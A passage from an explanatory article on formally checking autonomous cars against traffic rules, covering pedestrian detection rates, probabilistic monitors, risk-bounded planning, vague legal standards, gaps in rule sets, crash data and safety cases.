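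Later work used street recordings from the nuScenes dataset. In *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), a camera-based detector found only 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 metres. The simulated car met its requirements about 20% of the time, even with a maximum speed of 1. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter that builds on both papers, repeats the analysis with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector correctly classified 1,849 pedestrians, classified 56 as other objects and missed 1,002, a detection rate of 64%. The results were far below the probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of safety-critical systems.

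These figures are not estimates of how often robotaxis fail to stop. Each detector used a single type of sensor, and the camera detector had been trained on different data. The calculation also treats time steps as independent. A real car tracks objects over time, so one missed frame may not matter. But errors can also persist. A detector that misses someone in dark clothing will probably miss them in the next frame too, in which case the extra steps help less than calculated.

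The detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. For planning, it usually matters whether anyone is there, not how many people there are. If detecting anyone counts as a success, the lidar rate rises to 72% for scenes with only pedestrians within 10 metres. But detecting a person behind the car then counts even if the detector missed someone in front. Dividing the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car lowers the rate to 65%. The proposition "there is a pedestrian" is therefore of little use without a location.

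The thesis chapter also derives a requirement on the detector from a requirement on the whole car. In its example, the probability that the car behaves correctly when a pedestrian is present must be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk. Simulations show that this probability is at least 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises. Combining the two gives r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, or about 96% at a distance of one unit. The example's safety target is weak, at only 89% for that distance, but the same calculation works with a stricter target.

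Errors in measured quantities need a different method. Probabilistic signal temporal logic attaches a probability to an STL formula. For example, P≥0.99[G[0,10](gap ≥ gap_min)] requires at least a 99% chance of keeping a minimum gap for ten seconds. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a monitor for such formulas. It learns the pattern of sensor errors by comparing past readings with true values. During a drive, it generates many possible true signals from the current readings and calculates the share that satisfy the formula. By the paper's sample-size formula, estimating the probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 signals. This method does not help if the sensor missed the vehicle ahead, because then there is no gap reading to vary.

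### Planning for uncertainty and risk

A planner can also account for uncertainty before the car acts. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes planners that use a probability for each possible state of the world instead of assuming one state is correct. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, Taheri and Aksaray (2025) apply a similar idea to tasks such as "first go to region 1, then go to region 2" when the robot has only a probabilistic belief about where the regions are. The robot revises its plan as it moves.

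Manas and colleagues describe classifiers that return a set of possible labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate. A car could follow the pedestrian rule whenever the set includes "pedestrian", but it would make more unnecessary stops.

The probability of satisfying a formula treats all violations alike. A plan with a 1% chance of touching a lane marking scores the same as one with a 1% chance of killing someone. Qi and colleagues therefore give each violation a cost c and reduce its weight the further ahead it lies:

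risk = E[Σ γᵗ c(zₜ)]

Here E is the expected value, zₜ is the state at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.8, an event five steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same event now. The planner looks for the best progress towards the target while keeping this risk below a threshold.

In a simulation with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the researchers gave a collision a penalty of 8. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 1 and then 5, the car stopped closer to the crosswalk. At 10, it hit the pedestrian. The researchers then added a soft threshold, which the planner may exceed when necessary, and a hard one, which it may not. This improved the planner's behaviour, but someone still has to choose the penalties and both thresholds.

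Qi and colleagues' planner accounts for uncertainty about what will happen next, but not about what the camera sees, because they labeled the scene by hand. To use the planner on a road, an engineer would have to add something like the confusion-matrix calculation.

### Road users the model leaves out

A proof about a driving plan covers only the behaviour included in its model of the world. In their left-turn example, Qi and colleagues assume that the oncoming car always moves forward, so the plan does not cover a car that stops in the middle of the junction.

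Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of safe-following proofs that assume the vehicle ahead never changes lane. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s with the 15-metre gap from the earlier worked example. The car in front swerves around a stationary lorry, which comes into view 40 metres ahead of the follower. The follower travels 15 metres before reacting, then brakes at 8 m/s² over the remaining 25 metres and hits the lorry at about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h. The safe-distance formula was true on the follower's own record until the lorry appeared, by which time braking could no longer prevent the crash.

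Mehdipour and colleagues recommend checking each plan during the drive against all legal movements of other road users and possible obstacles in hidden areas. If the car cannot find a safe plan in time, it falls back on a fail-safe manoeuvre, as SanDRA does. This would prevent the crash with the lorry, but the car would need to stay more than 60 metres behind every car it follows, in case a stationary vehicle is hidden just in front of that car, and other drivers would often cut into the gap.

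A planner that considers only legal movements by other road users does not account for drivers who run red lights. Some planners include illegal behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, which makes the car more cautious. Engineers have to decide which illegal behaviour to include, and they should state in the safety argument what they left out.

Conformance checking can test a model's assumptions by comparing the model with recorded traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues consider it underrepresented in research. They also observe that many papers consider only one source of uncertainty, such as other vehicles' movements or the ego vehicle's deviation from its own plan.

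### "Reasonable" has no agreed threshold

Section 22350 of the California Vehicle Code forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour in thick fog satisfies the formula G(v ≤ 65) but probably breaks this section, although only a court can decide that for certain.

An engineer can replace part of the vague standard with a calculation. For instance, the car could have to be able to stop within the distance it can see:

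v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ visibility

With a visibility of 50 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the highest permitted speed is 20 m/s, or about 45 miles per hour. This limit is sensible, but a court could still find 45 miles per hour unreasonable next to a school.

Experts can choose the formula's numbers, as Maierhofer and colleagues did, and give reasons that others can examine. Court decisions are a more authoritative source, but they usually concern one incident in one jurisdiction and seldom state a general number.

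Manas and colleagues describe a monitor that uses hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how much sideways movement normally interferes with another vehicle. They also mention researchers who allow a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how police enforce them. With that tolerance, a car traveling at 68 mph in a 65 mph zone satisfies the formula but still breaks the written law.

Common practice is also a poor guide to careful driving. Many drivers in the German motorway recordings broke the formalised safe-distance rule, and a threshold that accepted most of them would make their habit the standard. American courts have long held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what due care requires. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. Obeying a statute does not generally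 rule out negligence either.

Another option is to leave unclear cases to people. A monitor could report following gaps below one second as violations, accept those above three seconds, and send the rest to a reviewer. These limits are illustrative, but this method avoids imposing a sharp boundary that the law doesn't have. It takes reviewers' time and works only after the drive. During the drive, the car's planner has to choose a following gap immediately, so it still has to use a number.

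### Gaps in the rules

A car can satisfy a set of formulas because none of them covers what it did wrong. The thesis chapter on perception contains an example. Its main pedestrian requirement can be written as

G(ped → (¬before ∨ still))

where *before* means that the car is in the last cell before the crosswalk, and *still* means that it is stationary. A car travelling at two cells per step can jump over that cell. It is never in the cell while moving, so the formula is true as it drives past the pedestrian. The 2021 version closes this gap by covering all the later cells too.

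An overly cautious car can also satisfy a set of rules. Manas and colleagues describe a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop. Other drivers expect some assertiveness and keep going first, so the car may wait forever. It breaks no rule against entering too early, and F proceed sets no deadline. Adding a deadline would reveal the problem but not specify how the car should solve it. Edging forward might help, but doing so too early can be a violation.

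Mehdipour and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine whether a set of driving rules is complete. Testers can look for gaps by searching simulations for crashes in which every formula holds. The rules are probably incomplete if the autonomous vehicle caused such a crash, but they may be fine if another driver did. The search cannot prove that no gaps remain, and it finds only the kinds of crash that the simulator can represent.

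### Compliance and crash records

A car that obeys every rule can still crash because another driver hits it. A single violation is also weak evidence that a crash is likely. Most vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke a formalised rule within several seconds, yet very few motorway journeys end in a crash.

Waymo's robotaxis drove 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human benchmarks for the same cities. Waymo's own researchers led the study, but the differences are large. NHTSA still began investigating the company's school-bus violations later that year. A low crash rate is compatible with such violations because a car can illegally pass school buses many times before a child steps into its path.

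Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. A fleet could reduce crashes overall while increasing the risk to one group, such as pedestrians. It could also cause a crash by driving in a way that would be considered negligent for a human driver. Formulas can help with the second problem because a monitor that checks them can detect negligent driving before it injures anyone.

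Data on the worst crashes also accumulate slowly. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, and a software update can make the older miles less relevant. Violations are common enough to count within days. But before a company treats fewer violations as evidence of fewer crashes, it has to show that the two are connected.

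### Checking a learned driving model

Some driving systems use one large neural network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering commands. Checking such a network directly against a traffic rule is extremely difficult because the rule refers to pedestrians and stop lines, but the network's input is millions of pixel values. Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images containing a pedestrian.

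Badithela and colleagues explain that methods for verifying neural networks often apply only to certain architectures, and that researchers had demonstrated them on controllers with far fewer inputs than a perception system has. Exact verification of systems that combine neural networks with logical rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Manas and colleagues describe a faster approximation that computes upper and lower bounds on the system's output when an image changes slightly. If the bounds are too loose, the method cannot confirm that a safe system is safe. A successful check covers only small changes to the images tested, so it does not show that the system is safe on every street the car might enter.

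Monitoring avoids this problem because it examines only what the car did, so the computation grows with the length of the drive instead of the size of the model. In tests, Quansah and Bonnah's program checked 100,000 readings against each of five ordinary STL formulas in 8 to 17 milliseconds. At ten readings per second, 100,000 readings cover almost three hours of driving.

The monitor is fast partly because it discards readings that can no longer affect the result. For example, if it tracks the smallest gap over a recent period and reads 41, 35 and then 30 metres, it can discard 41 and 35, because neither can be the smallest while 30 is still in the period.

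The monitor inherits the network's mistakes if both use the same detections. A company can reduce this problem by giving the monitor a separate sensor, or by having people label some recordings afterwards.

### A formula as evidence in a safety case

A safety case breaks the broad claim that a system is safe enough into smaller, testable claims. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, uses this approach. Manas and colleagues also describe legal safety cases, which are arguments that a vehicle breaks the law only when justified.

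Suppose a company uses the earlier formula G((ped ∧ ¬oncw) → ¬X oncw) to claim that its car does not drive into an occupied crosswalk. That claim depends on several others.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula matches the law | A lawyer's verdicts on example drives | A lawful drive that violates the formula |
| The car detects pedestrians often enough | Detection rates by distance and lighting | A much lower rate at night |
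| The planner satisfies the formula when detection is correct | Model checking or reachability analysis | A counterexample |
| Other road users behave as the model assumes | A comparison with recorded traffic | A real movement that the model excludes |
| The car behaves the same way in service | Monitoring, with people labelling a sample of recordings | A pedestrian in the images but not in the log |

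The minimum detection rate from the confusion-matrix work could be the target for the second claim. A general perception score is less suitable on its own. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes one with five grades from "insufficient" to "excellent", but warns that the score does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The sample of labelled recordings in the last row has to be large. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen encounters with pedestrians and find that the car missed none, the company can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim of less than one miss in a million would take about three million encounters without a miss. If reviewers find a pedestrian the car missed, the company has to revisit its detection claim, even if the monitor reported no violation on that drive.
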